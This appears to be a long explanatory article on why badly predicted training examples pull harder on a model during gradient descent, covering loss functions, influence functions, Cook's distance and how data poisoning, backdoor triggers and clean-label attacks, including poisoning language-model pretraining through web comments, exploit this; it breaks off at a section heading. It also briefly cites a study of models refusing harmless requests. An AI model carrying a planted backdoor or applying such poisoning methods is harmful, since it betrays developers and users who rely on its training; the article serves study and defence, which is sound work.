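# High-loss training examples: why they have more influence on a model, and how data poisoning uses this

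## Loss, gradients and data poisoning: the terms needed

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change how a machine learning model behaves after training. In ordinary training, examples that the model predicts badly tend to change it more than examples it predicts well, although the training rule gives them all the same weight. Much of the research on data poisoning relies on this effect. Attackers, defenders and people who want to keep their data out of other people's models all use it.

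Suppose a spam filter is trained on a thousand emails, and ten of them are ordinary messages that somebody labelled as spam by mistake. Each email has equal weight in the average error that training tries to lower, so the ten mislabelled emails have 1 percent of the weight. If the filter correctly judges whether each email is really spam, with the same confidence every time, a common measure of error gives about 0.018 for each correctly labelled email and about 4.018 for each mislabelled one. The ten mislabelled emails then make up roughly 69 percent of the total error, and most of the reduction that training can still achieve would come from changing the filter to fit them.

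### A classifier and its training

A model is a formula that turns an input into an output, and its parameters are the numbers in the formula that are set during training. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimization, represents each email as a list with one entry for every word in the language, which is one if the word occurs in the email and zero if it doesn't. The label is +1 for spam and −1 for anything else. A simple model keeps one weight per word, adds up the weights of the words present and subtracts a threshold, and a positive score means spam. Even this model can have many parameters. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) uses a standard collection of news stories for the same kind of two-class problem, and the collection's vocabulary of 47,152 words gives the model about as many parameters.

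The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts one example. In a first example, *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, so the average loss is the share of wrong answers. This loss jumps when an answer flips and is constant otherwise, so it doesn't show which small change to the parameters would help. Bottou and colleagues instead use a smooth loss, log(1 + exp(−hy)), where h is the score and y the label. A score of 4 gives a loss of 0.018 if the label is +1 and 4.018 if it is −1, which are the figures used above. A score of 0 means the filter is undecided, and gives a loss of 0.693 for either label.

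The same score of 4 means a 98 percent probability of spam. The prediction error is the gap between that probability and the value given by the label. It is 0.02 if the message is labeled spam and 0.98 if it is labeled ordinary.

Training looks for the parameters w that make the average loss over all n examples small:

R(w) = (1/n) · [f₁(w) + f₂(w) + … + fₙ(w)]

Here fᵢ(w) is the loss on example i. Equal weighting means that every loss has the same coefficient, 1/n. Reweighting is any rule that gives some examples larger coefficients than others, for instance by counting misclassified examples several times. Equal weighting doesn't limit how large a single loss can be or how steeply it changes with the parameters.

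That steepness is the gradient: the direction and size of the parameter change that would raise an example's loss fastest. Training steps go the opposite way. One could average the gradients of all thousand emails before each step, but with large data sets this is slow, and the usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which draws one example at random and steps on its gradient alone:

new w = w − α · (gradient of fᵢ at w)

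The number α is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, each step generally averages over a small random group of examples, called a minibatch. Examples are still weighted equally, in that each has the same chance of being selected. Bottou and colleagues point out that a single step need not lower the average loss, because it depends only on the examples drawn, but over many steps the model tends towards a good fit to the whole training set. A mislabelled email is therefore as likely to be selected as any other, and when it is, it usually has a larger gradient than an email the filter already handles well.

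Language models train in the same way. Each example is a passage of text, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the example's loss is the average of the losses on those predictions. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that comes next.

### What it means for an example to matter

People say that a training example "matters" in at least three senses, and they can disagree about one and the same email.

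An example's most immediate influence is the change it makes to the model's parameters in one training step, which is the learning rate times the gradient, with the sign reversed. This influence can vary during training. An email may change the filter a lot the first time it comes up and hardly at all on the last pass, when the filter has already adapted to it. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) describes accounts of influence based on such steps as crediting an example with its actual contribution during training.

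An example's influence can also mean its effect on the final parameters. To measure this for one email, we train the filter on all thousand emails, train it again on the other 999, and subtract one set of parameters from the other. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call this difference Cook's distance, after the statistician who studied it in regression. Without further qualification, "influence" means this kind of counterfactual measure of how much the trained model would change if the example were absent from the data.

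The last kind of influence is an example's effect on one behaviour of the finished model. A firm may care only about whether invoices from its largest supplier reach the inbox, not about the model's 47,000 weights. We again compare training with and without the example, but now measure the loss on one such invoice. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this pointwise influence, and count it as positive when including the example lowers the loss.

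One of these quantities can be large while another is small. A mislabelled email can have a large gradient but no effect on the final filter, because the gradients of fifty correctly labelled emails with the same words cancel it out. An email can also shift many weights without changing how the filter classifies the supplier's invoice, if the invoice contains none of the affected words and the threshold stays the same. But even a slight shift in the weights can change the classification if the invoice's score was already close to the threshold.

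Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that if the data contains several copies of an email, deleting one to measure its influence is likely to change nothing, even though the copies together have a real effect. Their measure, TracIn, avoids this problem by deleting nothing. It goes through the training steps that used the example and adds up how much each step lowered the loss on the prediction of interest. Poisoners rarely use only one example, so it is natural to consider the influence of their examples as a group. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a set of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects.

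The influence of an example can also vary from run to run, because training starts from random parameters and uses the data in random order. An attacker does not know which starting parameters and data order the victim will get, and so has to build examples that work on average across possible runs.

### Loss before, after and without

"High loss" is just as ambiguous, because a loss always belongs to an example together with a particular set of parameters.

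The loss before training on an example is its loss under the model just before the model first trains on it. How informative this is depends on what the model has already learned. A linear filter that starts with all its weights and its threshold at zero gives every email a loss of 0.693, so at the start the loss can't distinguish hard emails from easy ones. In fine-tuning, which continues training an already trained model on new data, the loss before training can separate familiar examples from surprising ones from the start.

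An example's loss after training is its loss under a finished model that had the example in its training data. This loss can be low because the model has memorised the example. Bottou and colleagues describe an extreme case, a function that stores every training example with its label and answers arbitrarily on everything else. Its training loss is perfect, but it is useless on new mail. Large neural networks are less extreme, but they have enough parameters to memorise a good deal, and can reach a training loss near zero even on randomly assigned labels.

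The loss without the example is the example's loss under a model trained on all the others. For a single mislabelled email among 1,000, this loss stays high however large the model is, because nothing in the other 999 supports the wrong label. But if ten near-identical emails are mislabelled and one is left out, the other nine may still teach the model the mistake and so keep the loss on the omitted email low. Subtracting the loss after training from the loss without the example gives the example's influence on its own loss, which Pruthi and colleagues call self-influence and Hammoudeh and Lowd call memorisation.

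Later confusions come largely from mixing up these terms. A mislabelled email that the model has memorised has a low loss after training, but it would have a high loss under a model trained without it. Sorting the data by the finished model's loss therefore places the email among the easy examples, while holding it out first places it among the hardest, and both measurements are correct. The claims "poisoned examples have high loss" and "poisoned examples have low loss" may describe the same data at different points. Similarly, "this example matters" may refer to the example's effect on a training step or on the finished model.

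Attackers and defenders also have access to different losses. An attacker chooses examples before the victim trains the model, and can at best estimate the loss on them for a model that hasn't trained on them. A defender who receives a finished model can measure the loss after training. To learn what the loss was before or while the model trained on the examples, the defender must have monitored the training run or must retrain the model.

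### Kinds of poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. A poisoned example is one that the adversary has inserted or modified. Data poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input to a finished model, and from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly.

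Some poisoning attacks aim to lower a model's overall accuracy. Researchers call these indiscriminate, untargeted or availability attacks. In an early example from 2008, the attacker sends spam filled with words from legitimate mail. The spam filter's owner correctly labels it as spam, and the filter starts to block legitimate messages. Such attacks are hard to hide once they work, because the usual accuracy figures fall.

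A targeted attack changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs, such as one supplier's invoices, without affecting the rest. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so a routine accuracy check will not reveal the attack.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign or a phrase in a text. The attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's preferred label, and the model learns a strong link between the two (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*). Unlike other poisoners, the attacker needs access to both the training data and, later, the model's inputs. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. They also report accuracy on ordinary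 inputs, which should stay high if the backdoor is to go unnoticed.

A poisoned example is clean-label if its label looks correct to a person, whatever the attacker's goal. In label flipping, by contrast, the attacker changes the label and leaves the input as it is. *SAGE* (2026) notes that clean-label attacks are stealthier, because each example agrees with its label on inspection. They are also the only option when the attacker doesn't control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus software or some other outside process assigns the label. The attacker can't mislabel a file to make the model predict it badly, and has to create an input whose label is hard to predict.

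### Who can alter the data, and what they know

Collecting data from the open web lets strangers contribute to the data set. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) distinguish between outsiders who place corrupted data online and wait for a crawler, and those who can send it directly to the collector, as users of a spam filter or a chatbot can. An attacker can also buy expired web domains that a published data set still points to.

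*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes the least privileged attacker in recent work, somebody who posts comments on public web pages, probably with automated tools, and has no access to the developer's systems. This attacker does not know which pages the crawler will visit. A comment reaches the training data only if the page accepts it, the text extraction keeps it and the developer's filters let it through. The attacker can, however, test comments against publicly released filters in advance.

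For language models, this route targets pretraining, the long first stage of training on web-scale text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) contrasts it with poisoning later stages, such as training on instructions or human preferences, which requires access that ordinary web users don't have. An attacker has the most access when a customer outsources the whole training job to a dishonest firm. The firm then controls the training procedure as well as the data, and the customer can only test the finished model.

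Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows, which is separate from what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings, while in a black-box attack they know almost none of this. Grey-box attacks fall in between. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who has the pretrained model but not the data that the victim will fine-tune it on. The white-box setting is seldom realistic, and researchers use it mainly to test defences against the worst case.

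Attackers who know less usually train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, on similar data and design their examples against it. This matters a good deal for attacks that depend on loss, because the attacker can measure only how badly the surrogate predicts an example, and the victim's model may predict the same example well. Cinà and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows in advance the exact inputs that the model is supposed to get wrong. Papers often leave this unstated, although some attacks fail without that knowledge.

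### Owners who alter their own data

Some people tamper with training data to protect themselves or their work rather than to attack a model. Goldblum and colleagues describe tools that let people alter their own photographs before posting them, so that facial recognition systems built from scraped pictures fail to recognize them. With *TextCloak* (2026), the owner of a text modifies it before release to protect it against unauthorized fine-tuning. Data treated this way is called unlearnable data, and *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) also lists schemes that keep it usable for authorized users.

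These owners are technically poisoners. They have the advantage of controlling every example they publish, but they seldom know who will train on the data. Some of their alterations raise the loss by making the data harder to predict. Others make the data so easy to predict that the loss is low almost from the start, which leaves little error for training to correct.

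## Why a badly predicted example pulls harder in each training step

An example changes the model only through its gradient, and the prediction error is one factor in that gradient. When the error is close to zero, so is the gradient, and a step on that example hardly changes the parameters. This holds for a spam filter with 47,000 weights and for a language model with billions. The loss function determines how quickly the gradient grows with the error. A large error can still produce a small gradient if the other factors are small.

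### Error times sensitivity

The parameters affect an example's loss only by way of the model's output h. The chain rule therefore splits the gradient into two factors:

gradient of f at w = (slope of f as h changes) × (gradient of h at w)

The size of the first factor is the example's pull. The second factor is how sensitive the model's output is to its parameters, and it doesn't depend on the label.

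Squared loss is the usual choice when the output is a quantity, such as a delivery time in minutes. With f = ½(h − y)², the slope is h − y, the prediction error. If the model predicts 11 minutes, a delivery that took 12 has a pull of 1, and one that took 58 has a pull of 47.

For the spam filter's logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−hy)), the slope is −y / (1 + exp(hy)). The fraction 1 / (1 + exp(hy)) is the probability the filter assigns to the wrong label, so the pull again equals the size of the prediction error. The sensitivity is the list of ones and zeros that represents the email, plus an entry for the threshold. A training step therefore moves the weight of each word in the email by the learning rate times the error and doesn't change the weights of other words. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write out the same gradient and note that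 its error factor gives badly fitted points more influence, so outliers can dominate the parameters.

A model with many classes has one score per class, z₁ to z_V. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, which works out to

f = −z_y + log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V)]

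where y is now the correct class. The slope for the score z_k is the probability p_k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on how single training examples change predictions, writes all the slopes together as the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Suppose a language model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "car" 0.1, and the text continues with "dog". The slopes are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. A training step pushes the score of "dog" up and the other two down, "cat" most of all. With two classes, this is the spam filter's gradient again.

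### Ten examples against 990

For cross-entropy, the pull on the correct class's score is 1 minus its probability:

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The pull grows fiftyfold as the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.5. It only doubles between 0.5 and 0.01, although the loss grows almost sevenfold. At a probability of 0.0001 the loss would be 9.21, but the pull can't rise above 1. Once the model gives an example a low probability, an attacker gains little more pull per step by making the example even less probable.

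If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 990 of 1,000 examples and 0.01 on the other ten, the 990 have a total pull of 990 × 0.01 = 9.9, and the ten have a total pull of 10 × 0.99 = 9.9. One percent of the data then pulls as hard as the other 99 percent, provided the sensitivities are similar in size and the pulls within each group point in the same direction.

The second condition is a strong one. Gradients that point in unrelated directions partly cancel, and the length of their sum grows only with the square root of how many there are. If the 990 gradients are unrelated, their pulls add up to about 0.31 instead of 9.9, and ten similar examples would pull about thirty times as hard. If instead the ten are unrelated, as scattered labelling mistakes may well be, their total is only 3.1. Poisoned examples that share a trigger or a target are more likely than accidental errors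 to have gradients that point in similar directions.

A badly predicted example makes up a larger share of the total loss than of the total pull. In the spam filter with ten mislabelled emails, where every score has a size of 4, the ten account for 69 percent of the loss but only about 36 percent of the pull. Each has a pull of 0.982, for a total of 9.8, while the 990 correctly labelled emails have a pull of 0.018 each, for a total of 17.8.

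Each example's share of the total pull also changes during training. A filter that starts with all its weights at zero gives every email a probability of 0.5, so ten mislabelled emails begin with exactly 1 percent of the total pull. As the filter learns to classify the other emails, their pulls shrink, while those of the ten mislabelled emails stay the same or grow. Ren tracked predictions on individual examples through training, using artificial data and a set of small photographs with some wrong labels. Predictions on hard examples followed a zigzag path, which Ren attributes to the changing prediction error. One would expect such a path if similar examples first move the prediction away from the given label, and the example's own growing pull later moves it back.

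### How the choice of loss changes the effect

Under squared loss, an example's pull grows with its error without limit, so one extreme value can outweigh any number of good ones. The slope of absolute loss, |h − y|, is 1 or −1 whatever the size of the error, so a delivery that took 58 minutes pulls no harder than one that took 12.

Suppose a model must predict one number for five delivery times recorded as 9, 10, 11, 12 and 58 minutes, where the 58 is a typing mistake. Under squared loss, the pulls balance at the mean, 20 minutes, which is far from all four correct times. Under absolute loss, they balance at the median, 11. The Huber loss, introduced in 1964 and one of the starting points of robust statistics, combines the two. It is quadratic for errors up to some limit k and linear beyond it, so the pull grows with the error up to k and then stays constant. With k at 4, the pulls balance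 at 11.5 minutes. Cross-entropy behaves somewhat similarly. Its pull grows with the error at first and levels off near 1, so extreme values affect it less than they affect squared loss, but a confident mistake still pulls about a hundred times as hard as a confident correct prediction.

Classifiers can also use losses that are less steep for confident mistakes. One example is the absolute loss on probabilities, 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) observe that cross-entropy implicitly gives more weight to examples whose predictions disagree with their labels, because its gradient contains the factor 1/p. They conclude that the absolute loss, which lacks this factor, treats every sample equally. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural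 Networks* (2026) instead describes the absolute loss as reducing the gradient of misclassified examples.

Both descriptions are right, because they measure from different places. A small change in p changes the absolute loss by the same amount at any value of p. But training changes p by way of the scores, and near 0 or 1 a change in the score hardly affects the probability. This adds a factor of p(1 − p), which is tiny for confident mistakes. Ren finds the same factor when squared loss is applied to softmax probabilities. For a model with one score, the pulls on that score are:

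| Loss | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Squared loss on probabilities, (1 − p)² | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Absolute loss on probabilities, 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Under the absolute loss, an example that the model gets confidently wrong pulls no harder than one it gets confidently right, and the examples it is undecided about pull hardest. The generalized cross-entropy of Zhang and Sabuncu, (1 − p^q)/q, approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals the absolute loss at q = 1. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions* also discusses the unhinged loss, which reduces the effect of wrong labels in another way, by keeping the gradients of correctly classified examples large.

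Badly predicted examples pull harder under cross-entropy, which most classifiers and language models use, but not always under losses designed to tolerate wrong labels. Zhang and Sabuncu found that one such loss, the absolute loss, made learning harder and lowered accuracy, especially on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. This may be because an untrained network with 100 classes gives the correct one a probability of about 0.01, so under the absolute loss nearly every example, including the correctly labelled ones, starts with almost no pull (see the last column of the table).

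### When a larger loss guarantees a larger gradient

The link between loss and pull can be proved for models with a single output. Theorem 4.1 of *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) shows that if one example has a larger loss than another, the gradient of its loss with respect to the output is also larger. The theorem requires a loss function that is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning that its slope always increases with the output. The function must also either decrease throughout or be symmetric about zero.

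The proof starts with a loss that decreases throughout. The example with the smaller loss then has the larger output, so its slope is higher, by convexity. The slope of a decreasing function is never positive, so a higher slope is closer to zero and the gradient is smaller. A symmetric loss consists of two mirror-image curves of this kind, and the same argument works on each side. Logistic loss meets the conditions as a function of hy, and squared loss meets them as a function of the error h − y. The absolute loss on a quantity doesn't meet them, because its slope is constant on each side. The last two losses in the table don't either, because they aren't convex in the score.

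With more than two classes, Hammoudeh and Lowd say that the theorem generally applies but that the ordering is sometimes imperfect. The ordering can fail for softmax cross-entropy because the gradient's length also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong classes. Suppose the model gives one example a probability of 0.30 on the correct class and 0.70 on a single wrong class. It gives another example 0.25 on the correct class and 0.75 spread evenly over 75 wrong classes. The second example has the larger loss (1.39 against 1.20) but the shorter gradient (0.75 against 0.99).

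This exception is mild because the length always lies between 1 − p and about 1.41(1 − p), so the order can flip only when two examples have similar errors. A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the gradient with respect to the output, while training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, which also includes the output's sensitivity to the parameters.

### Examples with the same error but different gradients

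In the spam filter, if we leave out the threshold, an email with 400 different words has a sensitivity of length 20, the square root of 400, and an email with four different words has a sensitivity of length 2. If the filter's error is 0.1 on the long email and 0.9 on the short one, their gradients have lengths of 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The long email changes the parameters more, even though the filter predicted it better. An unusual input can therefore have a large effect without a large error. A related property in regression is called leverage.

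In a neural network, the sensitivity also depends on the current parameters, so we can't tell from calculus alone whether the largest errors have the largest gradients. Measurements suggest they mostly do. When Hammoudeh and Lowd trained an image classifier on two groups of pictures, the ratio of the groups' typical gradient lengths closely followed their losses.

Similar evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a language model trains on its own answers and each answer's reward determines whether training makes it more or less likely, and how strongly. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measured the gradient of single tokens over all of a model's parameters. The gradient's length was roughly proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, as the softmax formula would suggest if sensitivity varied little. Improbable tokens tend to dominate each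 update, even though it averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The paper treats this as a defect because the gradients of probable tokens also matter for learning.

The pattern can also reverse. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) tracked gradients in the language model Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on mathematics. Improbable tokens had much larger gradients while the model was still close to the version that had written the answers, but probable tokens dominated once it had moved further away. The training method removes a token's contribution when its probability has changed by too large a ratio, and these ratios vary most for improbable tokens, so much of their prediction error no longer affected the parameters.

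### The effect on other inputs

The prediction error also leaves out where the pull points, and this decides which other inputs it affects. For a model with one output, two substitutions are enough to work this out. A step on a training example moves the parameters by −α × (prediction error) × (gradient of h at that example). The output at another input then changes by approximately the dot product of its own gradient with that movement. Together these give

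change in h at the other input ≈ −α × similarity × prediction error

The similarity is the dot product of the two gradients of h: multiply them parameter by parameter and add up the results.

For the linear spam filter, the formula is exact, and the similarity is the number of distinct words the two emails share, plus 1 for the threshold. Suppose the filter is 98 percent sure that an email is ordinary, but its label is spam, and the learning rate is 0.1. One training step on this email raises the score of a supplier's invoice that shares twelve words with it by 0.1 × 13 × 0.98, or about 1.27, and the score of an invoice that shares no words with it by 0.098. If the email's label had been correct, the error would have been 0.02 and the first invoice's score would have changed by less than 0.03.

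Whether the filter now blocks the invoice depends on the invoice's score before the step. If the score was −1, the increase of 1.27 raises the probability of spam from 27 to 57 percent, and the filter blocks the invoice. If the score was −4, the probability rises only from 2 to 6 percent, and the invoice still gets through.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the many-class version of this decomposition to language models:

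change in log-probabilities at the other input = −α · A · K · G + remainder

G is the prediction error on the training example, which is the model's predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. K is the similarity, now a matrix with an entry for each pair of classes, and is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. A accounts for the model's current prediction on the other input, as the invoice's earlier score did above. The remainder is the error from treating the model as linear over one step. It shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so the approximation is good for small steps but can be poor for large ones.

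Ren's thesis illustrates the formula with handwritten digits. After one training step on a picture of a 4, the network gives a higher probability of "4" to a similar-looking 9, while its prediction for a 0 hardly changes. The ranking of how strongly digits affect one another stayed fairly stable over most of training, so these small effects could accumulate, though they faded as the network approached its final state. The thesis also describes pairs of contradictory training examples, where learning one lowers the model's confidence on the other. This drop is proportional to the model's error on the example it is learning.

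Ren and Sutherland use the decomposition to propose an explanation for why language models sometimes hallucinate by answering one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the decomposition to study why models refuse harmless requests, says that computing the similarity directly is infeasible for a model with seven billion parameters, because it requires multiplying matrices with a row or column for every parameter. The paper simplifies its analysis by considering only the first token of the response. In a large model, the error on an example is easy to compute, but the example's effect on another specific input usually has to be estimated.

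### Optimizers that rescale the step

The formulas so far assume plain stochastic gradient descent. Many training runs instead use Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimizers keep running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divide the first by the square root of the second. If all gradients were twice as large throughout training, the steps would be nearly the same. Examples within one minibatch still keep their relative pulls, because Adam rescales the gradient after it is averaged over the batch.

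The size of an error can matter much less between batches. Suppose a word has not occurred for thousands of steps, so both of Adam's running averages for its weight are close to zero. With Adam's usual settings, the next email containing the word moves that weight by about three times the learning rate, almost regardless of whether the error is 0.99 or 0.09. Plain gradient descent would move it eleven times as far for the larger error as for the smaller one. An account of an example's influence therefore has to follow the optimizer the developer used. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) provide one for AdamW. Their framework, ExPLAIND, rewrites the trained model as a kernel machine, a model whose predictions are weighted sums of similarities to its training examples, and derives influence scores for individual training steps.

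## From one step to the final model: residuals, leverage and influence functions since 1977

An example that causes a large update in one training step may have no lasting effect on the model, so measuring its influence on the final parameters normally requires fitting the model again without it. For least squares, which fits a linear model by minimizing squared loss, an exact formula gives the result without a second fit. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) used this formula to build the measure now called Cook's distance, and recommended that regression programs print the distance for every data point.

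### Removing one point from a least-squares fit

The formula follows from the fact that the pulls balance in a finished fit. Let w be the weights fitted to all the data, and w₋ the weights fitted without one example, whose inputs are x. Under w, the inputs of all examples, each multiplied by its residual, add up to zero. Under w₋, the same sum over the remaining examples is zero, so including the omitted example makes the sum x · d, where d is that example's error under w₋ (its label minus the prediction). Subtracting the first sum from the second gives

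w − w₋ = S⁻¹ · x · d

With one input per example, S is the sum of the squared inputs. With several, S is a matrix that also records how the inputs vary together. The example's effect on the weights is proportional to d, its error under a model trained without it.

Multiplying both sides by x shows that including the example moves its own prediction by v · d, where v = x · S⁻¹ · x is its leverage. The residual r that remains is therefore (1 − v) · d, and the fit to all the data is enough to compute the change:

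w − w₋ = S⁻¹ · x · r / (1 − v)

An example's leverage is the share of its error that disappears when the fit includes the example. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is high for examples whose inputs are unlike those of the other examples.

Fitting a single number to the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 by least squares gives their mean, 2. Each value has an input of 1, so S is 5 and every leverage is 0.2. The 10 has a residual of 8, and removing it lowers the mean by 8 / (0.8 × 5) = 2. Each 0 has a residual of −2, and removing one raises the mean by only 0.5. Because the leverages are equal, influence is proportional to the residual, so the worst-fitted value has the most influence.

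A line through the origin fitted to three points at (1, 1) and one at (10, 0) gives a very different result, with a slope of 3/103, or about 0.029.

| Point | Residual | Leverage | Loss after training | Loss without the point | Slope once the point is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each point at (1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.020 |
| (10, 0) | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 50 | 1 |

The far point has the smallest residual, yet removing it changes the slope about a hundred times as much as removing one of the others. Its residual is small because it has so much influence on the slope. Its loss during training wouldn't reveal this influence either. If training starts from a slope of zero, the far point's loss starts at zero and, with small steps, never rises above 0.04. As soon as the near points pull the slope up a little, the far point pulls it back with ten times the force of its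 small error, because its input is 10.

The loss without the example is therefore a better guide to influence than the loss after training, but influence also depends on the example's inputs. A point at (0, 50) would have a very large loss with or without training on it, but no influence, because every line through the origin predicts 0 at x = 0.

Cook's distance combines residual and leverage. It is the squared error on an example when the model is fitted without it, times the example's leverage, divided by the number of parameters and by the typical squared residual. Cook gave the distance a statistical scale by measuring how far removing an example moves the estimate relative to its confidence region, the range of parameter values compatible with the data. An example with a residual of one standard error and a leverage of 0.9 can have the same distance as one with a residual of 5.2 standard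 errors and a leverage of 0.25.

In a data set on US employment from 1947 to 1962, Cook found that 1956 had the largest residual (measured in standard errors) and 1962 had the highest leverage, but 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, had the most influence. Removing 1951 moved the estimate to the edge of a 35 percent confidence region, although its raw residual was the fourth largest of the sixteen. Dividing each residual in Cook's table by one minus the leverage gives the error for that year when the model is fitted without it. This error is largest for 1951, at 2.7 times the typical residual, compared with 2.2 times for 1956.

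Statisticians had earlier looked for outliers mainly among the largest residuals. Hammoudeh and Lowd recount that this is right if outliers come from a shift in the mean of normally distributed data, but not necessarily if they come from a larger variance. They also note that replacing the mean of the squared residuals with their median lets the fit withstand corruption of up to half the data.

### Influence functions

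Most models have no exact deletion formula, and retraining without each example in turn would take one training run per example. In 1980, Cook and Weisberg warned in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* that a fitted model may reflect the unusual features of a few cases more accurately than the overall relationships in the data. The influence function they studied is an approximation that extends well beyond linear regression, and Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in 2017. One changes an example's weight in the training average by a small amount ε, rather than removing the example, and works out how the best parameters change.

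The new parameters minimize R(w) + ε · f(w), where R is the average loss and f the loss on the example. At the minimum the gradient of this sum is zero. The original parameters already make the gradient of R zero, and after a small move Δ that gradient becomes approximately H · Δ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Leaving out smaller terms gives H · Δ + ε · (gradient of f) = 0, so

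Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · (gradient of f at w)

The influence function is the factor that multiplies ε, and it equals the negative inverse Hessian times the example's gradient. Removing one example from a data set of n corresponds to setting ε to −1/n.

Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the resistance of the other training points. Where the average loss curves steeply, a small change in the parameters raises the loss on the other examples a lot, so one example can't shift the parameters far. In the spam filter, an email adds resistance only to the weights of the words it contains. If the filter is equally confident about all its emails, the weight of a word found in a hundred of them has a hundred times the resistance of the weight of a word found in one. Emails the filter is more confident about add less resistance. Each contributes p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability of spam, so an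 email at 0.98 adds less than a tenth of the resistance of one at 0.5.

For least squares, the influence function gives S⁻¹ · x · r, which is Cook's formula without the division by 1 − v. It predicts that removing the 10 from the five values will lower the mean by 1.6, but the true change is 2. For the far point on the line, it predicts a change in slope of 0.028, but the true change is 0.97. The estimate uses the residual after training, so it can be far too small for an example whose residual is small because training shifted the model to fit it. This bias also affects the search for poisoned examples with low final loss.

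For logistic loss, Koh and Liang write out the effect of a little extra weight on the loss of a test input. With labels of +1 and −1, it is

−(product of the two labels) × (error on the test input) × (error on the training example) × (x_test · H⁻¹ · x)

The training-error factor gives high-loss examples more influence, which is why "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" says that outliers can dominate the parameters. The paper tests the formula on a model trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, recomputing the influence scores with either this factor or the Hessian left out. Without the training-error factor, many training images that should have had almost no influence received high scores. Without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every other one appeared harmful, although many images with the same label actually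 raised the test loss.

Koh and Liang also compared the estimates with the results of retraining. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits trained on 55,000 images, predicted and actual changes in the test loss matched closely for the 500 most influential images. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that hadn't finished converging, the correlation over the top 100 images was still 0.86.

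A case study in "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" shows what a residual alone misses. From a set of 20,000 diabetic patients, the researchers removed most of the children, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. The resulting model wrongly predicted readmission for many other children. For one such error, the influence scores of the four were 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest. Inspecting the weights would not have revealed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. With so few children in the data, the other patients did little to constrain that coefficient.

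The second study used about 4,100 emails, a tenth of which had flipped spam labels. Koh and Liang ranked the emails by estimated self-influence. Checking them in this order uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking them in order of training loss, highest first.

### Models as sums of their training examples

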